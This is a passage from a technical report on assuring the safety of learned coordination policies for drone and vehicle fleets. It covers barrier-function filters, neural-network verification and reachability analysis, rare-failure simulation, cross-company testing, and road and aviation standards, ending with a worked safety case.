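In Zongo and Wei's tests, the filter almost always found a permitted action, which makes the remaining near mid-air collisions (NMACs) more worrying. If drones start in the safe set and every command keeps them in it, no NMAC should occur. Either the neighbours changed speed, or the drones were already outside the safe set according to the pessimistic picture, in which case the condition only requires h to recover gradually. The paper doesn't separate these causes. An assessor should ask for a log of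 how often each assumption failed, because a proof is worth little if its assumptions often fail.

Including the brakes in the barrier solves part of the problem. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use

h = √(2A(d − D)) − c,

where d is the distance, c the closing speed and A the braking available to the pair. For the drones 195 metres apart, with A = 2.57 m/s², this gives 22.1 − 28.5 = −6.4, so the state correctly counts as unsafe. The other agent's behaviour enters through A. For two robots, Wu and colleagues add their braking together, which is valid only if both run the filter. For a person who might accelerate towards the robot, they subtract the person's acceleration from the robot's braking.

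A barrier that is correct for each pair of robots can fail when three interact. Suppose three robots in a narrow aisle must stay 1 metre apart, and each can brake at 1 m/s². The middle one stands still, and the other two approach it from both sides at 2 m/s, each 2.6 metres away. Each pair with the middle robot has h = √(2 × 2 × 1.6) − 2 = 0.53, and the outer pair has h = 0.10. These values are positive, so every pair counts as safe. But each outer robot needs 2 metres to stop and has only 1.6 before it gets too close. The calculation for each pair assumes the middle robot can back away, but it can't back away from both. Wu and colleagues prove that such states also exist on an open floor, where robots can move sideways.

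They then simulated a warehouse in which people ignore the robots. With eight robots, the filter cut the share of 40-second episodes with a separation violation from 100% to 22%. With 32 robots, it was still 70%. The violations were mostly shallow, typically 10–17% of the required distance at their deepest, and each followed a moment when a robot's safety conditions contradicted one another. Training a policy with the filter already in place lowered the figures to 12% and 65%. Adding the filter before training is probably better than adding it afterwards, because the policy can learn to avoid situations that the filter can't solve.

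Software can check at each moment whether any safe combination of actions exists. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compare what the safety conditions demand with what all the robots' motors and brakes can supply. They also divide the avoiding action among the robots to maximize the smallest margin any robot has left. In their simulations, this cut the share of steps without a safe action from about 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. But the check covers only the present moment. An action that is safe now may lead to a state with no safe action a second later, so a designer still has to prove that a safe action will always remain available (recursive feasibility) or provide a fallback.

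### Switching to a simpler controller

A filter can also temporarily replace the policy. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way, describes this arrangement as run-time assurance. A monitor tracks the aircraft while the complex function flies it. If the aircraft approaches a set limit, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function that engineers can verify fully, such as one that makes the aircraft stop and hover.

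The monitor must act while the recovery can still work. This limit is similar to a car's last permission point. A multirotor flying at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, and it travels another 20 metres between checks if the monitor runs once a second, so the limit must be at least 60 metres from the obstacle. The monitor also needs a separate source of position data, because if it shares the policy's satellite receiver, the same false signal can give both a wrong position.

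With this design, the proof covers three simpler parts instead of the network, and a developer can retrain the policy without repeating all of it. The main drawback is that agents can make less progress. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) tested a hand-written barrier filter that brakes as hard as possible whenever it finds no safe action. Almost no agents collided, but many never reached their destinations. The few collisions probably came from the gaps between time steps. In a fleet, the recovery functions also have to be safe together, since ten drones that all stop and hover in one corridor block it for everyone behind them.

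### Learning the barrier itself

Writing a barrier by hand is difficult for agents with complicated dynamics and many neighbours. GCBF+ therefore trains two networks together, one for the barrier and one for the policy. Each agent's barrier value depends only on what is within its sensing range. The condition is

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 for every agent,

where α is now a constant that limits how fast h may fall. Zhang and colleagues prove that a function with this property keeps any number of agents apart, so a barrier trained with eight agents could in principle cover a thousand.

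The training data come from simulated runs. The software labels an agent's state safe if the current policy keeps the agent safe for the next 32 steps in most of the test environments, and unsafe if there is a collision. It leaves doubtful states unlabelled. Training penalizes a negative h in safe states, a positive h in unsafe states, and any violation of the condition above.

A policy trained with eight agents and eight obstacles guided more than 98% of 1,024 agents to their destinations without a collision among 128 obstacles, but about 20 agents could still fail in one run. In denser or more complicated settings with over 1,000 agents, sometimes little more than 80% avoided collisions. Six small real drones swapped places 32 times without a collision, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 9% per trial. Deadlocks also became more common as the space filled up,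 because the method relies on a simple controller to move agents toward their destinations, and that controller can't resolve deadlocks.

A successor called DGPPO works without equations for how the agents move. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) define the barrier as the worst safety value that will ever occur if all agents keep following the current policy. Following the policy can't make this value worse, because the value already accounts for everything that will happen. DGPPO estimates the value from simulated runs, much as it estimates future reward. Safety rates in simulation were close to 100%, but the proof applies to the exact value, which the neural network only approximates.

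This gap between the theorem and the network affects all learned barriers. The *GCBF+* paper says it is difficult, if not impossible, to prove that the trained network always keeps agents safe. A developer who uses a learned barrier to supervise a learned policy has two networks to test or verify.

The condition in GCBF+ also holds only if all the other agents follow the same policy. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a related restriction, that all robots must move alike. It describes each robot to the network by how much the robot could change its velocity in each direction within a short time. In one test, four robots of types used in training shared a small floor with a robot of a new type that could only drive forwards, and none collided. Robots did collide in the same test when the networks identified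 them by type. All five robots ran the same policy, so the result does not cover a competitor's robot running a different one.

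## Testing and proving a learned policy

A filter limits the harm a policy can do, but its guarantee depends on assumptions that sometimes fail, so an assessor also needs evidence about the policy itself. The assessor can start with a proof about the network alone, which takes the least effort, then move on to proofs about the network controlling a moving vehicle, then simulation, and then tests with other companies' policies. Each later step includes more of the real traffic but loses some certainty.

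### Proofs about the network alone

Most research on such proofs has used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for larger drones. The prototype's table of scores filled more than 2 GB, a lot for certified avionics, so researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

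Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that these networks should have. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, a network should never advise "clear of conflict". Every property has the form

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X,

where N is the network, X a region of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. Tests can only sample X. A verifier searches for an input in X that breaks the property, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

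The neurons make proofs difficult. Each one adds up its weighted inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a tiny network calculates y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). To prove that y never exceeds 1, a verifier might first find the largest value of each term. Each can reach 1, so this only proves that y is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1.

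An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues split on a neuron only when they had to, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. They proved for 42 networks that the output is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. But one property took 50 hours to prove for a single network, and the search on another property never finished.

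A network can also violate a property for an acceptable reason. On 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score of any advisory even though the intruder was distant and slow. The researchers accepted this because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. An assessor should ask who made each such decision, since people may be tempted to excuse a network by declaring the property wrong.

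### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, which had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about whether the ACAS Xu networks satisfy the same ten properties. Three tools answered every question, showing that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The field is also growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, compared with 30 sets in 2026.

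Large networks are still hard to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track, but only 80% of those about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. A coordination policy that takes a short list of distances and speeds is closer to that size, so an assessor can reasonably demand proofs of this kind. That demand is harder to justify for a policy built on a large transformer, because the vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers.

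Tools can sometimes verify learned barriers too. In one set of problems, a single network combines the barrier, the policy and the equations of motion, and the tools must determine whether a system that starts in the safe set always stays there. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. These systems have two to six state variables, whereas eight drones with positions and velocities in two dimensions have 32.

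Verifiers also give wrong answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them in one set of problems. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no such answers, although two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that other software can check, but treat this as a longer-term goal. Until then, an assessor should ask for agreement between two tools that share no code.

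*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists as another limitation that people can express only a narrow range of properties for a network. It is easy to write down "never advise clear of conflict in this region", but "never cause a collision" is not a property of the network, since it depends on how the aircraft responds.

### Following the policy over many steps

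A network can satisfy every property it is checked against and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each property covers only one decision. For example, a network that never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead could still advise a strong left turn for one second and a strong right turn for the next. The aircraft would turn 3 degrees left and then 3 degrees back, and continue towards the intruder.

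A proof of safety therefore has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's command moves the vehicle and the new position becomes the network's next input. The usual method is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could get into:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as all positions in a box 100 metres wide.
2. Find every command that the network could give somewhere in this set.
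3. Move the set forward by one time step under each command, and enlarge it to allow for wind and sensor errors.
4. Check whether the new set includes a collision. If it doesn't, go back to step 2.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability to verify two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

Predicting a drone's possible positions forward in time can raise false alarms. Suppose a drone always misses an obstacle by 60 metres, passing to the left from some starting points and to the right from others. Many tools store the possible positions as one convex shape, which has no dents or holes, so the shape includes the obstacle in the middle. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) avoids this problem by starting from the obstacle and working out which earlier states lead to it.

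Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 networks. They defined a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such states into small boxes. For each box, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier under each possible command. They then ran the network on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and kept the ones where it would have given that command. They repeated this until either no earlier states remained, which meant the box was unreachable, or they found a path that began more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) away, where the system is not yet active. They replayed any such path on the original network without rounding, and used a finer grid if no NMAC occurred.

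They tried to prove the networks safe and found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) within a minute. In one case, the intruder came from behind and the drone was already moving clear of its path, but the network turned the drone back into it. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder's direction changed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as values at opposite ends of its input range. A developer can remove that fault by supplying the sine and cosine of the angle instead.

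Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, so they could attribute any failure to the networks alone. The networks are a compressed early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to the published ACAS Xu standard. They did get a proof when they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, close to the speed of sound. The proof covers the system with rounding and checks for an NMAC only once a second. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product, so that the network behaves like a large table and the proof applies to the system that flies. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly.

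### More than two agents

If each agent has d quantities with m possible values each, n agents have m^(dn) joint states. On Bak and Tran's coarsest grid, a third aircraft could have about 59,000 positions, 240 headings and 12 speeds, so adding one would multiply the 1.27 million starting boxes by about 170 million.

Splitting the problem into pairs avoids this. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) calculate which relative positions of each pair lead to a collision one step later. If the only such positions are already collisions, the pair can never begin to collide, and if this holds for every pair, the whole group is safe. Pairwise barriers can fail when a third robot blocks the way, but this argument still holds because it covers the commands the policies will actually give, wherever the other agents are,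 and not just whether a safe command exists. However, each pair's calculation has to allow for every neighbour to which the policies react, so it still grows with the number of inputs.

The proof also requires knowing every agent's policy. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) avoids this requirement by checking for possible collisions during flight. Each drone calculates and broadcasts a box that should contain all its positions for the next four seconds, and any drone whose box overlaps another's takes evasive action. This works with learned or hand-written policies, but it predicts possible collisions without proving that they can't happen.

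| | Agents | Time needed | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bak and Tran | 2, simulated | 32 minutes before flight, for the highest speeds | Perfect sensors, straight-flying intruder, rounded inputs |
| Dong and colleagues | Up to 10, simulated | 200 to 320 seconds per pair before operation, then under 1.6 milliseconds per check | Linear equations of motion, small known networks, limited measurement error |
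| Phillips and colleagues | 8 real drones | About half a second to check the next 4 seconds | Simple motion model, working radio link |

Ten agents form 45 pairs, so one computer would need at most four hours to check them all. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) works forward in time to compute which states a platoon of vehicles can reach. A platoon has a fixed formation, so it is much easier to analyze than drones that meet at a crossing. None of these results comes close to a proof for dozens of drones with realistic sensors, so for dense traffic an assessor has to rely mainly on simulation.

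### Simulated encounters

An encounter model describes statistically how aircraft approach each other. To build one, researchers collect radar tracks, pick out the pairs that came close, and estimate how often each combination of speed, height, turn and climb occurs. Software then uses these estimates to generate as many new encounters as the test requires. Simulating each encounter with and without the avoidance system gives a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it.

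One encounter model isn't enough, because aircraft behave differently when a controller is guiding them. Serres and colleagues therefore separated encounters in which air traffic control links the two aircraft's movements from those in which the aircraft move independently. They also simulated the sensors, the pilot and the radio link. In their final runs, the equipment met only the minimum performance the standard allows, which is the right choice for a safety case because some manufacturer will build to that minimum. They varied one weakness at a time and found that three-second interruptions in the control link were acceptable.

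An encounter model describes traffic as it was before the new policy was introduced. If a learned policy makes drones slow down before a crossing, they will bunch up there and meet in ways that no recorded pair did. Anyone assessing a coordination policy should therefore ask for simulations of the whole traffic flow as well as of separate encounters.

### Estimating a rare failure with fewer runs

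Random simulation finds rare failures very slowly. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters with the ACAS Xu networks. On average, 1.5 million runs produced 17 near mid-air collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but it took about 21 million runs to produce one when the vertical gap was closing. By the rule of three, even a million runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million.

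Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. The estimate is

p = (1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ.

N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that run's conditions in real traffic divided by their probability in the simulator.

Suppose a neighbouring drone brakes hard in one encounter in 1,000, and the policy then fails one time in ten, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester makes the neighbour brake hard in half of 1,000 runs, and 50 of these fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of hard braking divided by its frequency in the test, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 runs to be as precise.

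The method works only if the tester knows which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the policy also fails once in 100,000 encounters when nobody brakes hard. The 500 runs without hard braking will almost certainly miss these failures. If one of those runs fails, its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and it raises the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0021. An assessor should ask for the largest weights, because if one or two runs account for most of the estimate, the tester has made the wrong conditions common.

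### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the dangerous conditions automatically. Researchers developed it to find failures in prototypes of ACAS X. A search program controls everything in the simulator that is normally left to chance, such as gusts, lost messages, sensor errors and the other aircraft's turns. It looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, … that ends in an NMAC and has the highest value of

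ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + …,

where p is the probability of each disturbance. If a run ends without an NMAC, the program gets a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so it learns which disturbances bring them closer. The search program is often a reinforcement learner itself, with the policy's failure as its reward.

Suppose a merging drone can fail in two ways. The first is a gust that occurs once in a million merges, which scores ln(0.000001) = −13.8. The second is three lost position reports in a row, at 10% each, while the drone ahead brakes hard, at 5%. Its probability is 0.00005, so it scores −9.9. The search should return the second, the more likely failure, and the developer learns that the policy relies too heavily on fresh data.

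The search produces an example of a failure, not a failure rate. A thousand less likely failures could together pose more risk than the most likely one. A search that finds no failure may have been too short, or unable to control the disturbance that would cause one. The method is most useful for identifying which conditions to make more common in importance sampling.

### Comparing the simulator with real operation

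All these figures depend on how well the simulator matches real traffic. The basic check is to replay recorded flights by giving the simulator the starting positions, wind and commands from each flight, then comparing the simulated path with the real one. The simulator's delays, position errors and message losses should also match the logs, including the rare long delays. The developer must hold back some flights for this comparison, because a simulator will match the data used to tune it.

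The next check is to compare the simulator's predictions with real logs for an event common enough to count. Suppose the simulator predicts that drones will come within 100 metres of each other 40 times in a month of deliveries. Chance alone could easily make the real number anything from about 27 to 53. The simulator therefore passes if the logs show 45, but if they show 70, it is leaving something out, and nobody should rely on its estimates for collisions, which are far rarer. Even if it passes, this is little evidence that it is accurate for encounters within 5 metres, where braking and sensor delay matter much more.

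Outdoor tests often expose wrong assumptions. Phillips and colleagues found that their first code, in Python, was too slow for the drones' computers and that the radios were too unreliable for central control. Broadcasting the boxes took 300 to 500 milliseconds, which was most of the time needed for each check. This delay would not have appeared in a simulator with instant messages. They also surveyed 330 papers on controlling groups of robots and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three drones.

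### Policies that have never met

Developers usually test a learned policy against copies of itself, which can hide serious faults. Suppose company A's drones have learned to turn left when they meet another drone head-on, and company B's have learned to turn right. Two A drones always miss each other, and so do two B drones, so each company can truthfully report a perfect record. But when an A drone meets a B drone head-on, both move to the same side because they face in opposite directions, and they collide unless something else intervenes.

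Testing each policy with every other one is called cross-play. Real learned policies show the same effect in a milder form. In the simulations over Frisco, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) between the two companies fell much less than those within each company. The problem is worst for small companies. If A operates 80% of the drones in an area and B 20%, and all of them mix at random, 80% of B's encounters are with A, so testing B's policy against copies of itself covers only 20% of B's encounters.

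If five companies each have two software versions, there are ten policies and 45 mixed pairs, and groups of three or more can fail even when every pair within them succeeds. Companies will not want to share their networks, but a test laboratory could hold sealed copies that accept observations and return commands. Each new policy would have to pass tests with all the sealed copies before it flies.

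An update creates the same problem within one company. If half the fleet has the new version, half of all encounters are between the old version and the new one. A verifier can help when the networks are small, because the competition's new problem format allows questions about two networks at once. A developer could ask whether the old and new versions would ever turn in opposite directions in the same situation.

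Safety needs to be measured again after each update to a learned policy, even if the update improves performance. In *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating the engineering of critical systems, a learned policy for groups of aircraft completed more missions after training, but the share of test runs with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The paper explains that the aircraft's controller treated loss of separation as a penalty to weigh against others, rather than treating separation as a verified limit.

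Tests involving aircraft and vehicles outside the system should begin with simple behaviour, because an intruder flying straight at constant speed was enough to defeat the ACAS Xu networks. Later tests should have the intruder hover, stop transmitting, or report a false position. Adaptive stress testing can then choose the intruder's turns and speed changes, which shows how unusual a pilot's behaviour has to be before the policy fails.

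The last variable is traffic density. Suppose a test with 21 drones gives 0.01 NMACs per flight hour. With 41 drones, the rate should double to 0.02 if the policy still resolves the same share of conflicts. If the test gives 0.05, the policy is failing to resolve 2.5 times as large a share as before. One possible cause is that the network receives data on only the five nearest drones, so it misses the sixth even if that drone is on a collision course. The tester should also record how long each drone waits. The density limit in the specification should be below the point where the NMAC rate or the waiting time starts to rise faster than the traffic.

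## Making the safety case under road and aviation standards

Before a regulator can approve a system, someone has to make a safety case, which connects the test results to a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Road and aviation standards determine much of what goes into it, but most of them cover one vehicle or one item of software, and behaviour that a person designed. Nobody designs a learned policy's behaviour line by line, and its worst failures can occur in interactions between different companies' products.

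### Road standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. The developer grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A higher grade requires stricter development and testing. This works well for the brakes, the radio and the computer that runs a learned policy. But two cars could enter a crossing at the same time because each car's policy predicted that the other would yield. Every component would have worked as built, so ISO 26262 would not cover the hazard.

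ISO 21448 covers functions that work as built but are inadequate for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. The developer looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and tries to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous scenarios. The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix is an example of a triggering condition. This standard suits a learned policy much better than ISO 26262 does. However, another company's software update can create a new triggering condition after the developer has finished searching.

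ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of both standards to AI components, including the data that developers train them on. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, an assessor can inspect the examples before training starts. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples, because the data depend on what the policy does and how the other agents in the simulator respond. An assessor has to judge the simulator and the other agents' policies instead.

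UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case as a whole. The developer must address a long list of topics, obtain an independent assessment, and define indicators that show during operation whether each claim still holds. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. It fits learned coordination best of the road standards, because a developer can include claims about other companies' cars. Its flexibility makes the result depend heavily on the assessor, since a weak argument can still cover every topic on the list.

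The United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving, Regulation 185, has not yet been adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

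The forum also approved a companion text, a Global Technical Regulation under a separate treaty. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that catalogues vehicle rules, it requires four things from a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning an organisation and procedures for finding and reducing risks
- validation in simulation, on a test track and on real roads
- a safety case for the whole driving task
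- monitoring and reporting after the cars enter service

According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on this kind of evidence than on strict pass/fail tests. That is sensible for a learned policy, which could learn to pass a fixed test. But this approach also leaves a lot to interpretation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance was still under revision when a working party met in September.

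Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required level of safety as that of a competent and careful human driver. This benchmark is hard to apply to a fleet because a hundred identical cars that stop and wait at dark traffic lights can block a district, while one careful driver who does the same causes only a short delay.

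The United States is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. NHTSA will accept comments until 31 July 2027, and the possible chapters include safety cases and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Aviation standards

ARP4754B, from SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers work out how severe each failure would be, which determines an assurance level from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). They then turn requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system, and finally for each item of hardware or software.

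DO-178C then applies to the software. The developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement. At level C and above, tests must also execute every statement in the program.

A hand-written rule such as "slow down if the drone ahead is closer than 200 metres" easily meets these conditions. A neural network runs as a short loop of multiplications and additions, so one test input can execute every statement in it. The developer then has 100% coverage but still doesn't know whether the drone will slow down, because its behaviour depends on thousands of weights and no single weight traces back to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the existing standards for such problems.

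SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), to fill the gap. Its first issue is limited to supervised learning in which the model stays fixed after training, and to assurance level C or below. Developers therefore can't use it for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which a later issue will cover, or for a learned component that the safety assessment assigns level A or B.

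The committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The same page gives June 2027 as the target date for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

A developer might try to avoid the limit by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the first one's decisions. The standard might then apply to the copy, but following the standard would show that the copy matches the original. The developer would still need evidence that the original is safe.

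EASA classifies aviation AI by how much people are involved. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention. A policy that changes a drone's speed every three seconds without human approval belongs in Level 3. EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, address Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

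In June 2026, EASA (2026) added Level 3 and reinforcement learning to a concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. Comments on it closed on 12 August. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September the proposed rules were still awaiting EASA's responses to comments, and that a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation. EASA expects AI to be used in conflict resolution. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists detect and avoid and the management of drone conflicts among the uses of AI.

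| Document | Status | Main difficulty for a learned coordination policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition published in 2018 | A bad decision need not involve a fault |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Other companies can create new triggering conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Training data come from interaction with other agents |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Quality depends on the assessor |
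| UN Regulation 185 | Draft; in force in late January 2027 at the earliest | Benchmark is a single human driver |
| ARP4754B | Published in 2023 | Requirements apply to one aircraft |
| DO-178C | Published in 2011 | Weights do not trace to requirements |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | First issue leaves out reinforcement learning |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; awaiting EASA's responses in September 2026 | Leaves out Level 3 |

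Standards bodies revise these texts, so a safety case should name the edition it follows.

### Which documents cover joint behaviour

Two companies can each follow every standard in the table even if one's drones always dodge left and the other's always dodge right. If an assessor approves the two companies' drones separately, nobody has examined what happens when they meet.

The most reliable remedy so far is a common protocol. ASTM F3548-21 provides one for flight plans, and the ACAS X standards provide one for the last seconds before a potential collision. In both cases, a standards body worked out the joint behaviour once, so each manufacturer only has to show that its product follows the protocol. Companies that train their own policies lose this advantage unless something else restricts how those policies interact.

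Another approach is to agree on assumptions, as IEEE 2846 does for the behaviour of other road users. EU Implementing Regulation 2017/373 goes further for air traffic management. When a change affects several service providers, they must work out together how they depend on one another, and may rely only on agreed assumptions in their safety arguments. Drone fleets need a similar rule, but this regulation is written for air traffic service providers and involves aircraft operators only where feasible.

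The UN group on automated driving has begun to discuss whole fleets. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. These ideas would have been relevant in Wuhan and San Francisco, where the trouble was mainly within one company's fleet, but they would do little about the standoff in Austin, which involved three companies.

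### A safety case for one fleet's policy

Suppose company A's delivery drones share one learned policy that commands each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. A simple limiter checks every command. Other companies also fly drones in the region. The top claim of A's safety case is that, with version 7 of the policy, its drones collide with other drones less than once per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Collisions with crewed aircraft and injuries on the ground need separate claims.

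The case depends on four assumptions about the traffic:

1. At most 11 drones fly at the same height in the region, which is 60 kilometres square. This gives one conflict per 100 flight hours, where a conflict would bring two drones within 25 metres of each other if nobody acted.
2. At least 99% of conflicts are with drones that share their flight plans.
3. Other companies' drones use policy versions that A has tested its own policy against.
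4. One pass within 25 metres in 100 is a collision.

Company A then makes one claim for each layer and another for faults that affect all the layers. The last column uses the rule of three to show how much failure-free flying would be needed to prove each claim by operation alone.

| Claim | Evidence | Flight hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning misses at most 1 in 50 conflicts between drones that share plans | Filed plans compared with flown paths; tests of the overlap check | 15,000 |
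| The policy and its limiter fail in at most 1 in 10 of the conflicts that reach them | Simulations with other companies' policies; proofs about the network; staged encounters | 100,000 |
| Collision avoidance fails in at most 1 in 5 of the remaining conflicts | Simulated encounters with the drone's own sensors; staged encounters | 500,000 |
| A shared fault disables all three layers in at most 1 in 10,000 conflicts | Analysis of shared parts; tests with deliberate faults | 3 million |

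Testing the policy takes far more flying than testing the planner because only about 3% of conflicts reach the policy, or one every 3,400 flight hours. Eleven drones that each fly ten hours a day would take two and a half years to collect 30 such conflicts. Company A therefore has to rely mostly on simulation to test the policy, and an assessor should spend the most time checking whether that simulation matches real flights.

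Planning can't help with drones that don't share plans, so the chance that a conflict gets through all the layers independently is

(0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1) × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0006.

The shared fault adds 0.0001, for a total of 0.0007. With 0.01 conflicts per flight hour and one collision in 100 close passes, the rate is 7 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour. This meets the target, but any one of several modest errors would break the case:

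| What turns out to be wrong | Collisions per flight hour |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The policy fails in 2 of 10 conflicts instead of 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 21 drones share the height instead of 11 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5% of conflicts are with drones that share no plan, instead of 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The shared fault occurs in 1 conflict in 1,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The claim about shared faults is the weakest part of the safety case at the time of approval. No company will have three million hours of evidence by then, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 is largely an engineer's judgement. If that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the fleet misses its target even if every other claim is true. Company A could strengthen the claim by giving collision avoidance its own radar.

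An assessor can also compare the case with an independent list of hazards. *Survey of Methods for Assessing Safety Compliance of sUAS BVLOS Operations* (Kuo, Xue and Lee, 2024) uses accident reports to compile one for small drones. Its six entries are loss of control, straying from the plan, a lost radio link, lost navigation, failure to avoid another aircraft, and drones that don't comply with the rules.

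Kuo and colleagues also warn that a drone's emergency procedures may increase the chance of a mid-air collision if nobody notices that they have begun. Company A's case does not address this risk. A drone that loses its radio link and turns back to base flies against the traffic behind it and cannot warn anyone. The case therefore needs a further claim that the traffic service notices the lost link within a few seconds and that the return route stays clear of other drones.

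### Certify a limiter or assure the policy

Engineers disagree about how much of this argument should rest on the learned part.

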